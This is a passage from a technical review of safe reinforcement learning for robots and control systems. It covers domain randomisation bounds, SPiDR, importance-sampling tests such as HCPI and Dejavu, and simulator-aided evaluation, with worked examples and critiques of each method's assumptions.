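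The shield also changes the improvement guarantee, since SPIBB is now guaranteed to do approximately as well as the shielded baseline, not the original. If the shield removes action 4 from the four-action state, the baseline's estimated return falls from 2.6 to 2.2. A policy that returns 2.3 would then count as an improvement, although it does worse than the original baseline.

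## What is guaranteed when a policy is trained across many randomised simulators?

SPIBB needs a log from the real system, but roboticists often have to train a policy before any log exists. They usually use domain randomisation, which trains one policy across many simulators with randomly chosen parameters. At the start of each training run, the software draws new values for quantities such as mass, inertia, delays and sensor noise, which *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) lists among the usual choices. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues applied the idea to camera images. They trained an object detector only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within 1.5 cm. They suggested that with enough variety in the simulator, the real world may look like just another variation.

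### The average simulator and the worst one

Domain randomisation looks for the policy with the highest average return:

max_π E_{ξ∼μ} [ ρ(π, ξ) ]

Here μ is the distribution from which the software draws each simulator ξ. A robust MDP would replace the average over simulators with the minimum. Suppose one policy returns 10 in nine simulators and −20 in the tenth, while another returns 6 in all ten. Domain randomisation selects the first policy, whose average is 7, and worst-case planning selects the second. An operator with hundreds of batteries that vary in the same way as the simulators might reasonably choose the first policy too, but an operator with only one has to consider that it may behave like the tenth simulator.

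A high average return does limit the loss in each simulator. Suppose the best possible return is 10 in every simulator, so the second policy loses 4 in each. The first policy has a higher average return, so its average loss is below 4 and its losses across the ten simulators total less than 40. Since no loss can be negative, it loses less than 40 in any one simulator, and its largest loss is in fact 30. In general, if some policy loses at most C in each of M equally likely simulators, the policy with the highest average return loses at most MC in any of them.

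### Bounds on the loss in the real system

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, build their theory on this argument. They assume that the real system is one of the simulators, but nobody knows which. A run lasts H steps, with no discounting, and the policy may use everything it has seen so far in the run. They assume that training finds the policy with the highest average return. They then bound how far this policy's return falls below that of the best policy for the real system.

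To apply the averaging argument, Chen and colleagues need only show that some policy does well in every simulator. If any two simulators differ by an L1 distance of at least Δ for some state and action, a policy can visit those state-action pairs first, rule out simulators that don't fit the results, and then act optimally for the one that remains. Without this separation, two simulators may be too similar to tell apart, so Chen and colleagues instead use a learning algorithm that explores the system while keeping its accumulated loss low.

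The table gives the resulting bounds, leaving out constant factors. S is the number of states, and D is an upper bound on the expected number of steps an agent needs to get from any state to any other.

| Family of simulators | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|
| M simulators, separated by Δ | D M³ log(MH) log²(SMH/Δ) / Δ⁴ |
| M simulators, no separation | D √(M³ H log(MH)) |
| Infinitely many simulators | D √(d H log(HN)) / ν_ε + Lε |

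With separation, the loss hardly grows with the length of the run, H, because the policy identifies the system once and then makes few mistakes. Without separation, the loss grows roughly with √H, so the average loss per step still approaches zero. Chen and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable, because for any policy there is a family of M simulators in which it can lose an amount of order √(DMH).

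The bounds are hard to use for a particular robot. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can lose more than H. With D = 10, M = 10 and a constant factor of 1, the second bound drops below H only for runs longer than about 1.7 million steps, or about nine hours for a robot that acts 50 times a second.

The limit D also requires the agent to be able to recover from every state. A robot arm can do this after moving to the wrong position, but the requirement excludes many accidents, such as a car crash. Chen and colleagues show that without this assumption the loss can grow in proportion to H. In practice, training also doesn't reliably find the policy with the best average return. If the trained policy's average return is 1 below the best, the averaging argument allows an extra loss of M in the real system, because the whole shortfall may occur in one simulator. The theorems compare the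 policy with the optimum, so a policy that satisfies them can still be worse than the baseline.

### Why the policy needs memory

In the earlier two-action example, suppose that action 1 reaches the good state with probability 0.9 in one simulator and 0.1 in the other, and that action 2 does the reverse. A run of 1,000 steps contains 500 choices. A policy that tosses a coin at each choice reaches the good state half the time instead of 90%, so it loses 200 in either simulator. Always taking action 1 loses nothing in the first simulator and 400 in the second. A policy with memory can try action 1 five times and then stick with whichever action looks better. It settles on the wrong action less than 1% of the time and loses at most about 7 in either simulator.

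Roboticists often use a recurrent neural network for this memory, which carries information from one step to the next. Chen and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's robot hand, which was trained with randomised friction and object appearance.

Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, give a lower bound on the regret of a policy that cannot tell two systems apart. Suppose that in a certain state, action 1 is better by at least g in one system and action 2 is better by at least g in the other. A policy that sees only the current state must choose action 1 with the same probability q in both systems. Its expected regret for that choice is at least (1−q)g in the first system and qg in the second, so it is at least g/2 in one of them. More training data can't lower this bound. In the example above, g is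 0.8, and the coin toss loses exactly 0.4 per choice.

The argument works only if the policy has to choose between these two actions, because a third action that was nearly optimal in both systems would leave little regret. Han and Feng note that the same problem affects safety, because the action that avoids a collision on dry tarmac may cause one on ice.

Their own method uses recent transitions from the real system to estimate which kind of system it is. It starts cautiously and takes more risk as the estimate improves. They bound the extra expected cost by a constant times the error of this estimate, again assuming that the real system falls within the randomised distribution.

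### Continuous parameters and limited sensors

Simulators used in practice have continuous parameters such as friction, so the chance of drawing the real system's exact value is zero. The third bound in the table therefore uses ν_ε, the probability that a random draw lands within ε of the real system. L limits how quickly the policy's return changes between nearby simulators, and d and N measure the complexity of the simulator family.

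Wide parameter ranges loosen the bound because its first term is divided by ν_ε. If a parameter's range is ten times as wide as the region close enough to the real value, a draw lands in that region 10% of the time. With five such parameters, ν_ε is 1 in 100,000, so the first term is multiplied by 100,000. However, a range that is too narrow may exclude the real system.

This extension still assumes a finite number of states and actions. One line of work on continuous states studies linear systems. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Fujinami and colleagues that domain randomisation is as data-efficient as possible for these systems when data are plentiful. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) uses parallel simulation to compute the best controller for a randomised linear system with quadratic costs. Both results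 assume linear dynamics, which a walking robot doesn't have because its feet keep making and breaking contact with the ground.

Chen and colleagues assume that the policy doesn't know which simulator it is in but sees everything else. Their bounds don't cover a robot that relies on a camera, because it also has to work out the current state from its images.

### SPiDR and the cost of disagreement

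*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different requirement, a limit on expected cost. It first shows how a policy trained with plain domain randomisation can exceed such a limit even when every simulator is nearly right. In its example, an agent makes one choice and then stays forever in one of two states. The costly state gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 per step, and the other gives neither. In every simulator, the risky action leads to the costly state with probability 0.6 and the safer action with probability 0.5. In reality, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.6.

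With γ = 0.95 and a cost limit of 11.4, the risky action has a simulated cost of exactly 11.4 and the higher reward, so the trained policy takes it. Its real cost is 13.3. All the simulators in this example are identical, so running more of them would not reveal the error.

As and colleagues bound the real cost of a policy by

average simulated cost + γL_C/(1−γ) · average W(s, a)

where the second average covers both the simulators and the states and actions that the policy visits in them. W is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next states, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. L_C limits how quickly future cost changes with the state. If training adds an upper bound on the second term to the simulated cost and still meets the limit, the policy meets it in reality too.

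Calculating W requires the real system, so the SPiDR algorithm uses a substitute. At every step, it simulates the same action in n randomly drawn simulators and adds up the variances of the predicted next states, one for each component of the state. Calling this sum v(s, a), the new cost is

c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + λ v(s, a)

The policy then avoids actions whose outcomes depend on which simulator is used. But v also includes the randomness within each simulator. In the example, the simulators are identical, yet v is about 0.24 for the risky action and 0.25 for the safer one.

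The guarantee holds if λv is at least as large as the error term it replaces. To justify this, As and colleagues assume that the real transitions are close to the average of the randomised simulators, that the simulators themselves aren't too far from that average, and that predictions always have some minimum spread. Their bound on W also contains a term for the remaining mismatch, which v doesn't measure, so an engineer has to choose λ large enough to cover an unknown error. The team suggests starting with a large λ and lowering it in tests on the real robot until the cost approaches the limit.

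### How SPiDR performed

SPiDR met the cost limit in all six simulated tasks, while plain domain randomisation exceeded it in all six. Five tasks tested the policy on systems that varied parameters held constant during training, such as the length of a pole. The sixth trained a race car in a simple model and tested it in one with tyre forces and motor dynamics. On the three tasks that varied n, SPiDR stayed within the limit when n was 8 or more. The extra training time was small up to n = 32. SPiDR also met the limit on a pole-balancing task in which the policy received only three small greyscale images at a time, although the penalty used the simulator's full state.

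The hardware tests comprised five runs of a remote-controlled race car and ten runs of each policy on a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. The robot's cost was 1 whenever a joint entered the outer part of its range. SPiDR met the cost limits on both machines. Domain randomisation met them in simulation but clearly exceeded them on the real machines. The robot never fell in its ten trials under SPiDR, which is still compatible with a fall rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence. RAMU, a robust method trained in a single simulator, followed its commands in only 12% of trials.

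Tightening the cost limit during training wasn't enough for the race car, even with a limit of zero. A uniform margin also makes the policy cautious in states that the simulators predict well.

Han and Feng later compared SPiDR with their own method on two simulated tasks, navigation with a cost limit of 10 and driving with a cost limit of 20. The table gives the averages on test systems that differed from the training simulators.

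| Method | Navigation reward | Navigation cost | Driving reward | Driving cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 83.2 | 35.9 | 405 | 21.6 |
| SPiDR | 43.4 | 11.2 | 280 | 18.5 |
| Han and Feng | 49.6 | 8.9 | 365 | 16.8 |

SPiDR greatly reduced cost in the navigation task but still slightly exceeded the limit. Han and Feng report that SPiDR's agent sometimes avoided costs by stopping. Their own method had an advantage over SPiDR because it learned from the test system during deployment. The driving rewards also varied widely between runs.

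### When reality lies outside the family

In the original two-action example, suppose action 1 reaches the good state with probability between 0.55 and 0.65 in every simulator, but only 0.45 in reality. Always taking action 1 then has zero loss in every simulator but is the wrong choice on the real system. Memory may not help, because training never rewarded the policy for detecting when action 1 is the worse choice.

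The theorems of Chen and colleagues do not cover this case. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Qian, Storkey and He, 2026) does bound the effect of a difference between training and reality, but the bound grows with the Wasserstein distance between the two multiplied by the square of the run length. An operator would have to know that distance to use the bound.

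Engineers usually calibrate the simulator against the real machine before they randomise it, and can then adjust the randomisation ranges. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) describes methods that widen the ranges as the policy improves, and others that use real runs to correct them. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) lists several methods that fit the ranges to data, including SimOpt, which updates them after real runs; BayRn, which searches for ranges that work well using only a few real results; and DROPO, which fits them to a small existing log. The same work cites a pendulum experiment in which 20 to 50 real episodes substantially improved a policy trained with randomisation.

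Widening a randomised parameter's range helps only if some value in it reproduces the real system's behaviour. When As and colleagues widened their simulated race car's throttle range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, domain randomisation still exceeded the cost limit. The training model had no tyre forces, which changing the throttle setting doesn't supply. One alternative is to push the simulated robot with random forces, which can stand in for effects that the simulator leaves out. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* cites a study by Valassakis and colleagues in which this simple method was competitive with adapting the policy online.

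A simulator that fits past runs well may still have an error that appears only when the new policy enters unfamiliar states. Tangri and Calliess point out that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure and its assumed family of simulators. To certify a particular policy on a particular machine, they test it against data from that machine.

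## Can real data certify a policy when the simulator is not trusted?

An operator who doubts the simulator can use data from the real system to test a new policy. Running the new policy measures its return directly, but a bad policy would do damage during the test. Importance sampling avoids this by estimating the new policy's return from runs of the old one.

### Reweighting the old policy's runs

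Suppose a battery holds one unit of energy, and the operator has two periods to sell it. The price is 1 in the first period and 2 in the second. In each period, the baseline policy tries to sell with probability 0.5 and the new policy with probability 0.8. Trying to sell from an empty battery earns nothing.

Per-decision importance sampling gives each choice in the log a weight, which is the new policy's probability of that choice divided by the baseline's. A decision to sell has a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and a decision to hold has a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The method then multiplies each reward by the weights of all the choices up to that point.

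| Choices | First reward × weight | Second reward × weight | Estimate from the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell, sell | 1 × 1.6 | 0 × 2.56 | 1.6 |
| Sell, hold | 1 × 1.6 | 0 × 0.64 | 1.6 |
| Hold, sell | 0 × 0.4 | 2 × 0.64 | 1.28 |
| Hold, hold | 0 × 0.4 | 0 × 0.16 | 0 |

The baseline produces these four runs equally often, so the average estimate is 1.12. This equals the new policy's return, because that policy earns 1 with probability 0.8 and 2 with probability 0.16. The baseline's return is 1.

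The calculation does not use transition probabilities. The probability of a run is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the system's transition probabilities. Both policies run on the same real system, so the transition probabilities cancel when we divide one product by the other.

An older form of importance sampling multiplies the whole return of a run by the weights of all its choices. Its estimates have the same average, but it also multiplies the first reward by the weight of the second choice, which had no effect on that reward. In the example, the estimates become 2.56, 0.64, 1.28 and 0, and their standard deviation rises from 0.66 to 0.95.

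Both forms require the baseline's action probabilities. The baseline must also sometimes take every action the new policy takes, or the log will contain no runs with that action. When returns can't be negative, the missing runs make the estimate too low, which is safe if the return is a reward but dangerous if it is a cost.

### Testing a candidate on data it has not seen

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, use importance sampling to decide whether to replace a policy. Their method, HCPI, works as follows:

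1. Rescale the returns so that they lie between 0 and 1.
2. Put a fifth of the logged runs in a training set and the rest in a test set.
3. Use the training set to choose one candidate policy, preferring candidates that look likely to pass the test.
4. Use the test set to calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's return.
5. Deploy the candidate if the bound reaches a threshold, and otherwise keep the baseline.

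Without the split, the search would favour policies whose returns happened to look too high in the data. Even if the operator tested only two policies on the same runs, the chance of wrongly accepting one could be as high as 2δ instead of δ.

The user chooses the threshold. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues set it to an estimate of the initial policy's return, so the guarantee is only as reliable as that estimate.

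The exact version of the bound comes from *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015). It caps each weighted return at a constant c, takes the average over n runs, and subtracts

7c · ln(2/δ) / (3(n−1)) + √( 2s² · ln(2/δ) / n )

where s² is the sample variance of the capped values. The cap can only lower the estimate, so the bound remains valid. But with c = 10, δ = 0.05 and 800 runs, the first term alone is 0.11, on a scale where no return exceeds 1.

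HCPI can also use a t-test or a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. Their bounds are tighter but only approximate. In 100,000 repetitions on a skewed distribution that resembled weighted returns, the exact bound never failed, although its permitted failure rate was 5%. The bootstrap failed about 5% of the time.

On Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the exact version never changed the policy with 50 runs. It could find an improvement with 900 runs, and a variant that limited how far the candidate could move from the initial policy could find one with 400. An incremental version with the bootstrap needed as few as 50. Of the policies that passed any version of the incremental test on Mountain Car, fewer than 0.6% were wrongly accepted. There were no errors on a small grid or on an advertising problem built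 from a company's real data.

The guarantee covers one round of testing. The 2015 text states that the chance of at least one bad policy over k rounds is at most 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrects this bound to kδ, which reaches 1 after 20 rounds at δ = 0.05. The incremental version in the experiments also reused test runs that had influenced its later choices of which policies to collect data from and propose. Thomas and colleagues claim safety for this version only until the policy first changes, even with the exact bound.

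### Why long runs are difficult

Suppose the baseline chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the candidate chooses the first with probability 0.6. The weights are then 1.2 for the first action and 0.8 for the second. A run that takes the first action 50 times in a row has a weight of 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100.

Such a run almost never happens. A typical run takes each action 25 times and has a weight of 0.36. The average weight is exactly 1, so a few runs with large weights must offset the many with small ones. The average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.04 per step, reaching 7.1 after 50 steps. By a common rule of thumb, the log is then about as informative as a seventh as many runs of the candidate itself. After 1,000 steps the average squared weight is about 10¹⁷, so no realistic log would contain enough runs.

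The operator can keep the weights small by keeping the candidate close to the baseline, but each update is then smaller. The operator can also cap the weights, but when the aim is to limit a cost, a cap makes the candidate look safer than it is.

### Certifying policies from a simulator

In *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Berducci and Grosu (2022) adapt HCPI to safety requirements, such as keeping a pole from falling. They count each violation as a cost and test whether the expected discounted cost stays below a limit. In one variant, they train candidate policies on the predictions of a learned model.

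Tangri and Calliess extend the idea to an unlimited sequence of policies trained in a simulator. Their method, Dejavu, runs a safe baseline on the real system while it trains a candidate in simulation. It then keeps the candidate fixed while the baseline collects runs, and uses these runs to calculate an upper confidence bound on the candidate's real cost. If the bound falls below the limit, the candidate becomes the new baseline.

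Each run's score is the sum of its discounted costs, each multiplied by the candidate's per-decision weight up to that step. Dejavu caps the cumulative weight at ρ_max and adds an allowance for costs after the run's last recorded step. Capping each step's weight separately would be worse because, at a discount factor of 0.99, the cap would have to be below about 1.01 to keep the score's range from growing exponentially with the run's length. With a per-step cap of 1, the average score can't exceed the baseline's cost, however dangerous the candidate is.

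### A bound that allows early stopping

An ordinary confidence bound holds at one sample size, fixed in advance. An operator who checks it after every batch and stops at the first success has many chances to be wrong. Dejavu uses a betting confidence sequence, which holds simultaneously at all sample sizes.

To see how it works, divide each run's score by the largest possible score, so that the result Y lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the mean of Y is below m. Each run multiplies the gambler's money by

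1 + λ(m − Y)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the run. If the true mean is m or higher, the bets are fair or unfavourable. By Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. If it does reach 1/α, the operator can conclude that the mean is below m. Because the inequality covers every moment, the operator can stop as soon as this happens.

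With α = 0.05, the gambler's money must reach 20. If m is 0.5, λ is 1 and every run scores 0.1, each run multiplies the money by 1.4, so it passes 20 after nine runs.

Real tests take much longer because the cost limit is small compared with the largest possible score. In one of Tangri and Calliess's benchmarks, the limit is 5 and the largest possible score is about 272. Their formulas imply that a candidate that never incurs a cost needs about 430 runs of 1,000 steps each to pass the first test. A candidate with an expected cost of 4 needs more than 2,100 runs on average, but a test can collect at most 1,024.

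### Sharing the error budget

Dejavu divides a fixed error budget, 0.075 in the experiments, among all future tests. If every test had the same chance of error, the total would eventually exceed any limit. Dejavu releases half of the budget for the initial baseline, a sixth for the next, then a twelfth, and so on. These fractions add up to one.

The first test has an error level of 0.019, and Dejavu reserves an equal amount for later candidates in case the first one fails. If the first candidate passes, the next test reuses its level and adds 0.008. After a long series of successes, the level approaches 0.048. Reusing the level is valid because promoting a safe candidate is not the error that the budget covers. If the candidate was unsafe, the error has already happened, and only the first such error counts in the proof.

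If the first candidate fails, the second can use the same runs, but its error level is only 0.009. If the second also fails, the third has an error level of 0.003. A lower level requires stronger evidence, so each failure makes the next test harder to pass.

The experiments allow another 0.025 probability that the initial policy was unsafe. If the assumptions hold, the probability that at least one deployed policy exceeds the cost limit is therefore at most 0.1.

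### What a poor simulator costs

An inaccurate simulator doesn't make the test invalid, because the simulator only supplies candidates and every score comes from the real system. But it can supply candidates that are hard or impossible to certify. The number of real runs needed depends on the slack, the amount by which the candidate's real cost is below the limit. This number grows at least as fast as 1/slack, and as fast as 1/slack² when the scores vary widely.

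An optimistic simulator reduces the slack because it underestimates the real cost. If the candidate is unsafe, more data won't make it pass, except with the small probability of error that the test allows. In the worst case, every candidate fails and the baseline stays in place.

Tangri and Calliess also bound the slack in terms of the simulator's error, but their bound contains a factor of 1/(1−γ)². With costs of at most 1 per step, γ = 0.99 and an average total variation error of 0.01, the bound allows the real cost to be up to 99 higher than the simulated one. If the cost limit is 5, a bound this loose doesn't help an operator predict how much data a test will need.

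### What the certificate assumes

The guarantee does depend on the data and the way the candidate was made:

- The costs have a known maximum, and the cumulative weights never exceed the cap.
- Neither the current baseline's runs nor the results of earlier tests on them influence the candidate.
- The runs are independent and start from the same distribution of states.
- The real system doesn't change.

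The condition on the candidate is restrictive in practice. After a failed test, engineers can't correct the simulator with the new runs and then test the next candidate on those same runs. They can correct it with runs from earlier baselines, because each promotion starts a new set of test data. The last two conditions exclude many plants that run continuously without resets, and any machine that wears out.

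Dejavu also certifies only the cost. A candidate can pass if its cost is below the limit, even if it earns less reward than the baseline, so the certificate does not guarantee safe policy improvement in the usual sense. An operator could define the cost as the shortfall from the highest possible reward, but the limit would then have to come from the baseline's return, which is uncertain.

### Dejavu's experiments

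Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three simulated problems. In each, a second simulator with different settings played the part of the real system.

| Problem | Source of cost | Cost limit | Difference in the "real" system | Average weight kept after capping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot | Speed above 3.21 m/s | 5 | Motors respond 10–30% more strongly | 0.80 |
| Navigation | Entering a hazard | 8 | The same, plus a delay of one step | 0.92 |
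| Ice grid | Stepping on an icy tile | 1.4 | Moves succeed 30–40% of the time, not 50% | 0.98 |

The experiments compared Dejavu with three other methods, running all four with 20 random seeds each. HCPI tested its candidates on real runs, SPiDR trained with a penalty for disagreement between simulators, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO) learned directly on the real system.

Dejavu kept the rate of unsafe deployments within its budget on all three problems and earned more reward than the other safe methods. HCPI and SPiDR were also safe, but HCPI barely improved on the initial policy. CPO earned the most reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the limit. This is unsurprising because its theory limits the size of a violation but doesn't limit how often violations occur.

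The comparison with HCPI doesn't isolate the effect of the betting bound, because HCPI's candidate policies came from a single CPO update on a fifth of the real runs, while Dejavu's came from about four million steps of simulation. The reported totals include no real data for SPiDR, but Tangri and Calliess tuned its penalty on the "real" system and didn't count those trials.

Dejavu used between 8.7 and 9.6 million real steps on average on the first two problems, or about 48 to 53 hours of operation at 50 steps a second. The baseline would often be running anyway, so collecting this data may add little extra operating time.

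The last column of the table shows that the weights exceeded the cap in all three problems, so the theorem's assumptions did not hold. If the average retained weight of 0.80 applied at every step, the test on the running robot could understate the cost by up to 20, four times the limit. The real figure should be lower, because capping removes less weight in the early steps, which count the most. The safety results are therefore evidence that the method works in practice, but they do not confirm the theorem. Even with no failures in 20 seeds, the failure rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, more than the 10% the budget allows.

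The ice grid also shows a problem with the allowance for later costs. With runs of 100 steps and γ = 0.99, the printed formula gives an allowance of 36.6, so no candidate could meet a limit of 1.4. A candidate can pass only if the software treats the run as finished after 100 steps, with no later costs.

### Leaving uncertain decisions to the baseline

Weights cause much less trouble when decisions don't affect later ones, as when a doctor decides whether to treat a patient and the choice has no effect on the next patient. If the doctors in the log treated every type of patient with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, no weight exceeds 10.

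*Policy Learning with Abstention* takes advantage of this and avoids changing the baseline where the evidence is weak. The algorithm first uses half of the training data to find the best-looking policy in a chosen class, such as small decision trees. It then collects the other policies in the class that do almost as well. It can abstain where one of these disagrees with the best-looking policy, and it uses the other half of the data to choose which pattern of abstentions to use.

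During training, a policy that abstains is credited with the average outcome of treating and not treating, plus a small bonus p. If the bonus is counted, the shortfall against the best policy in the class shrinks roughly like 1/n, where n is the number of records. The guaranteed rate without the bonus is the usual 1/√n. The faster rate doesn't establish safety, because no patient benefits from the bonus.

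The baseline makes every decision on which the policy abstained. Safety comes from a separate test, which uses held-out data to check whether this combined policy is better than the baseline. The test estimates the difference in their performance directly. If the two agree on 80% of patients, those patients contribute nothing to the difference, and its standard error is less than half what it would be if they disagreed on everyone.

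The experiments covered five bonuses from 0 to 0.2, so each test used an error level of 0.01 to keep the total at 0.05. The test relies on a normal approximation, so the 0.05 limit is only approximate for small samples, though it held in the experiments.

With 500 records or fewer, testing the best-looking policy without abstention worked better. With 1,000 or more, the abstention method found improvements more often than that approach and both tested versions of HCPI, and the policies it accepted had the largest average gain. The abstention method handles only two possible treatments and can't be applied directly when a decision changes the states that follow.

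### Combining simulated and real trials

When failures do little harm, such as a robot arm dropping a cup, a team can run the new policy on the real system a few times. This removes the need for importance weights, but so few trials give an imprecise estimate. If 24 out of 40 trials succeed, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 43% to 75%.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, narrow this interval with simulated trials. Their method, SureSim, draws many task set-ups at random and recreates each in a simulator. The robot tries a random subset of them in reality. One version of the estimate is

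average result of the extra simulated trials + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs

The second average corrects the simulator's bias. Suppose 24 of the 40 real trials succeed, 26 of the matching simulations succeed, and 70% of 1,000 further simulations succeed. The simulator overestimates the success rate by 5 percentage points in the paired trials, so the corrected estimate is 65%.

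The simulations help more when the paired results agree more often. If the results differ in only 4 of the 40 pairs, the standard error falls from 7.7 percentage points to 5.1, a reduction that would otherwise take about 50 extra real trials. If they differ in 10 pairs, with 6 successful only in simulation and 4 only in reality, the standard error is 8.0, slightly higher than without the simulations. A simulator can therefore predict the overall success rate fairly well and still be of little use if it fails on different set-ups from the real robot.

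As in Dejavu, a poor simulator makes the test less efficient but not invalid. SureSim also uses a betting method to calculate intervals that are valid for any number of trials, if the set-ups are independent draws from the conditions the robot will face. In tests on robot manipulation, it needed 20–25% fewer real trials than a method without simulations to obtain similar bounds. Badithela and colleagues report a case where the simulator was too inaccurate to help. A hedged version limits the loss in such cases by giving a quarter of the allowed error to an interval based only on real trials.

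Tangri and Calliess considered a similar correction for Dejavu, using simulated costs to reduce the noise in each score. They rejected it because it would triple the range of possible scores, which would increase the data needed even when the simulator was accurate.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which introduces the MetaFine evaluation system, uses the same correction with scenes reconstructed from images. These methods estimate one policy's performance, but an operator who wants to replace a baseline has to compare two. A different 2026 paper with the same main title compares policies as trials arrive and can stop early without losing its error guarantee. It also accepts scores for partial success, which can reveal a difference sooner than counting successes and failures.

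Another way to save trials is to choose the most informative ones. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses a statistical model to decide which camera angles, table heights and object positions to try next, with a budget of 100 real trials. SureSim's intervals require randomly selected trials, so they would not be valid for trials chosen this way.

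## When do the guarantees become too conservative to use?

A guarantee doesn't help the operator if it allows a larger loss than any policy could cause. Many of the bounds in the earlier sections are this loose at realistic sample sizes. A few calculations show how much data they need to become useful and which parts of the formulas make them so loose.

### How many records are enough?

By SPIBB's safety theorem, from Laroche and colleagues, the allowed loss ζ is an error term minus the predicted improvement. With a threshold of N∧ records per action, the error term is

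4V_max/(1−γ) · √( (2/N∧) · log( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ ) )

With 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and returns of at most 1 in absolute value, the factor in front of the square root is 4/0.05 = 80. The logarithm is ln(4,000) + 25 ln 2 = 8.3 + 17.3 = 25.6. The error term is therefore 80 · √(51.2/N∧).

| Records per action, N∧ | Error term |
|---|---|
| 10 | 181 |
| 1,000 | 18 |
| 82,000 | 2 |
| 8.2 million | 0.2 |
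| 33 million | 0.1 |

Two returns in this problem can differ by at most 2, so unless the model predicts a large improvement, the theorem does not rule out any outcome until N∧ reaches about 82,000.

Laroche and colleagues' benchmark grid has this size and discount factor. Its baseline returns 0.4 and its optimal policy 0.6, so no policy can improve on the baseline by more than 0.2. If the model predicts improvements accurately, certifying that the new policy is no worse than the baseline takes at least 8.2 million records of each action that the policy changes. Reducing the error term to 0.1 takes 33 million. A log with 33 million records of each of the 100 state-action pairs would contain 3.3 billion decisions, or about two years of operation at 50 decisions a second.

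Theorem 8 of Petrik and colleagues, which bounds the loss of the simulator's optimal policy, requires less data, but requires it for every state-action pair. With R_max = 1, the bound is 760 times the largest error, so it falls below the largest possible loss of 40 only when that error is below 0.053. The counting formula gives an error of √(49.9/N), so N must exceed 49.9/0.053², or about 18,000 visits to every pair. Reducing the bound to 2, a twentieth of the largest possible loss, takes 7.2 million visits to every pair.

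### Where the slack comes from

The logarithm is not the main cause of the large record count. If the operator had to cover only one set of next states for one state-action pair, the logarithm would fall from 25.6 to 3.7, but an error term of 0.1 would still require 4.7 million records. The 2^|S| term matters more in large problems because every extra state adds 0.69 to the logarithm. With 1,000 states, the count rises from 33 million to about 900 million.

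The horizon has a larger effect on the required count. SPIBB's formula has one explicit factor of 1/(1−γ), and V_max can contain another. In the grid, the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, so V_max is 1. An operator who knew only that each reward is at most 1 would have to use V_max = 20. The required count grows with the square of V_max, so it would be 400 times as large, or 13 billion.

The remaining factor accounts for mistakes over 20 discounted steps. But runs in the grid end at the goal, and the two returns imply only about 8 discounted steps under the optimal policy and 12 under the baseline. Using these figures instead would reduce the count by a factor of roughly 3 to 6. For the battery, γ is 0.9999, so the 20 becomes 10,000. Even if V_max is 1 and only ten price distributions are unknown, an error term of 0.1 requires about 4 trillion observations of each price level.

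The formula also leaves out the value function, so a slip into a neighbouring cell of similar value counts as much as a change from the best possible future to the worst. If the values of an action's possible next states never differed by more than 0.2, the error term would be a tenth as large and the count would fall to a hundredth, about 330,000. To get this reduction, the operator must know which transitions are possible and have a reliable bound on how much the values differ.

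Finally, the bounds assume that every estimate is wrong by the maximum amount and in the most harmful direction, which rarely happens with sampling errors. Suppose a policy spends equal time in 25 states, and the errors there have independent effects of similar size. Because some errors cancel, their typical total is about 5 times the effect of one error, but a worst-case bound allows for 25 times. SPIBB's proof also bounds the new policy and the baseline separately, so it can count an error twice if it affects both.

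### A test of the proven bounds

Scholl and colleagues measured how much data the bounds need in Wet Chicken, the boat-and-waterfall problem, which has 25 states and 5 actions. The optimal policy returns 43.1, the baseline for this test returns 29.5, and a policy that acts at random returns 20.7. They required each method to guarantee a return of at least 21.5, which is 8 below the baseline. This is a weak requirement, since acting at random almost meets it.

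SPIBB could not be included because, by Scholl and colleagues' calculation, it would need a threshold of 1,832,114 records per action. That figure corresponds to δ = 0.95, and with their stated δ of 0.05 the theorem gives about 2.07 million. With either threshold, SPIBB would return the baseline unless the log held far more than 10 million steps. When they chose the threshold for performance instead, they used 7, which gives an error term of about 4,300 in a problem where returns lie between 0 and 80.

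They tested their repaired version of Soft-SPIBB, which limits the total change to the baseline's probabilities, with two error functions. One is based on Hoeffding's inequality, and the other uses the variance of the logged returns. They also tested DUIPI, which Schneegass and colleagues published in 2010. DUIPI estimates the variance of every action's value by carrying the errors in the transitions and rewards through the Bellman equation, then subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from each value.

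The table gives the average return over the worst 1% of 10,000 runs. The guarantee for both versions of Soft-SPIBB was 21.5 throughout.

| Steps in the log | Soft-SPIBB, Hoeffding | Soft-SPIBB, variance | DUIPI | DUIPI's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
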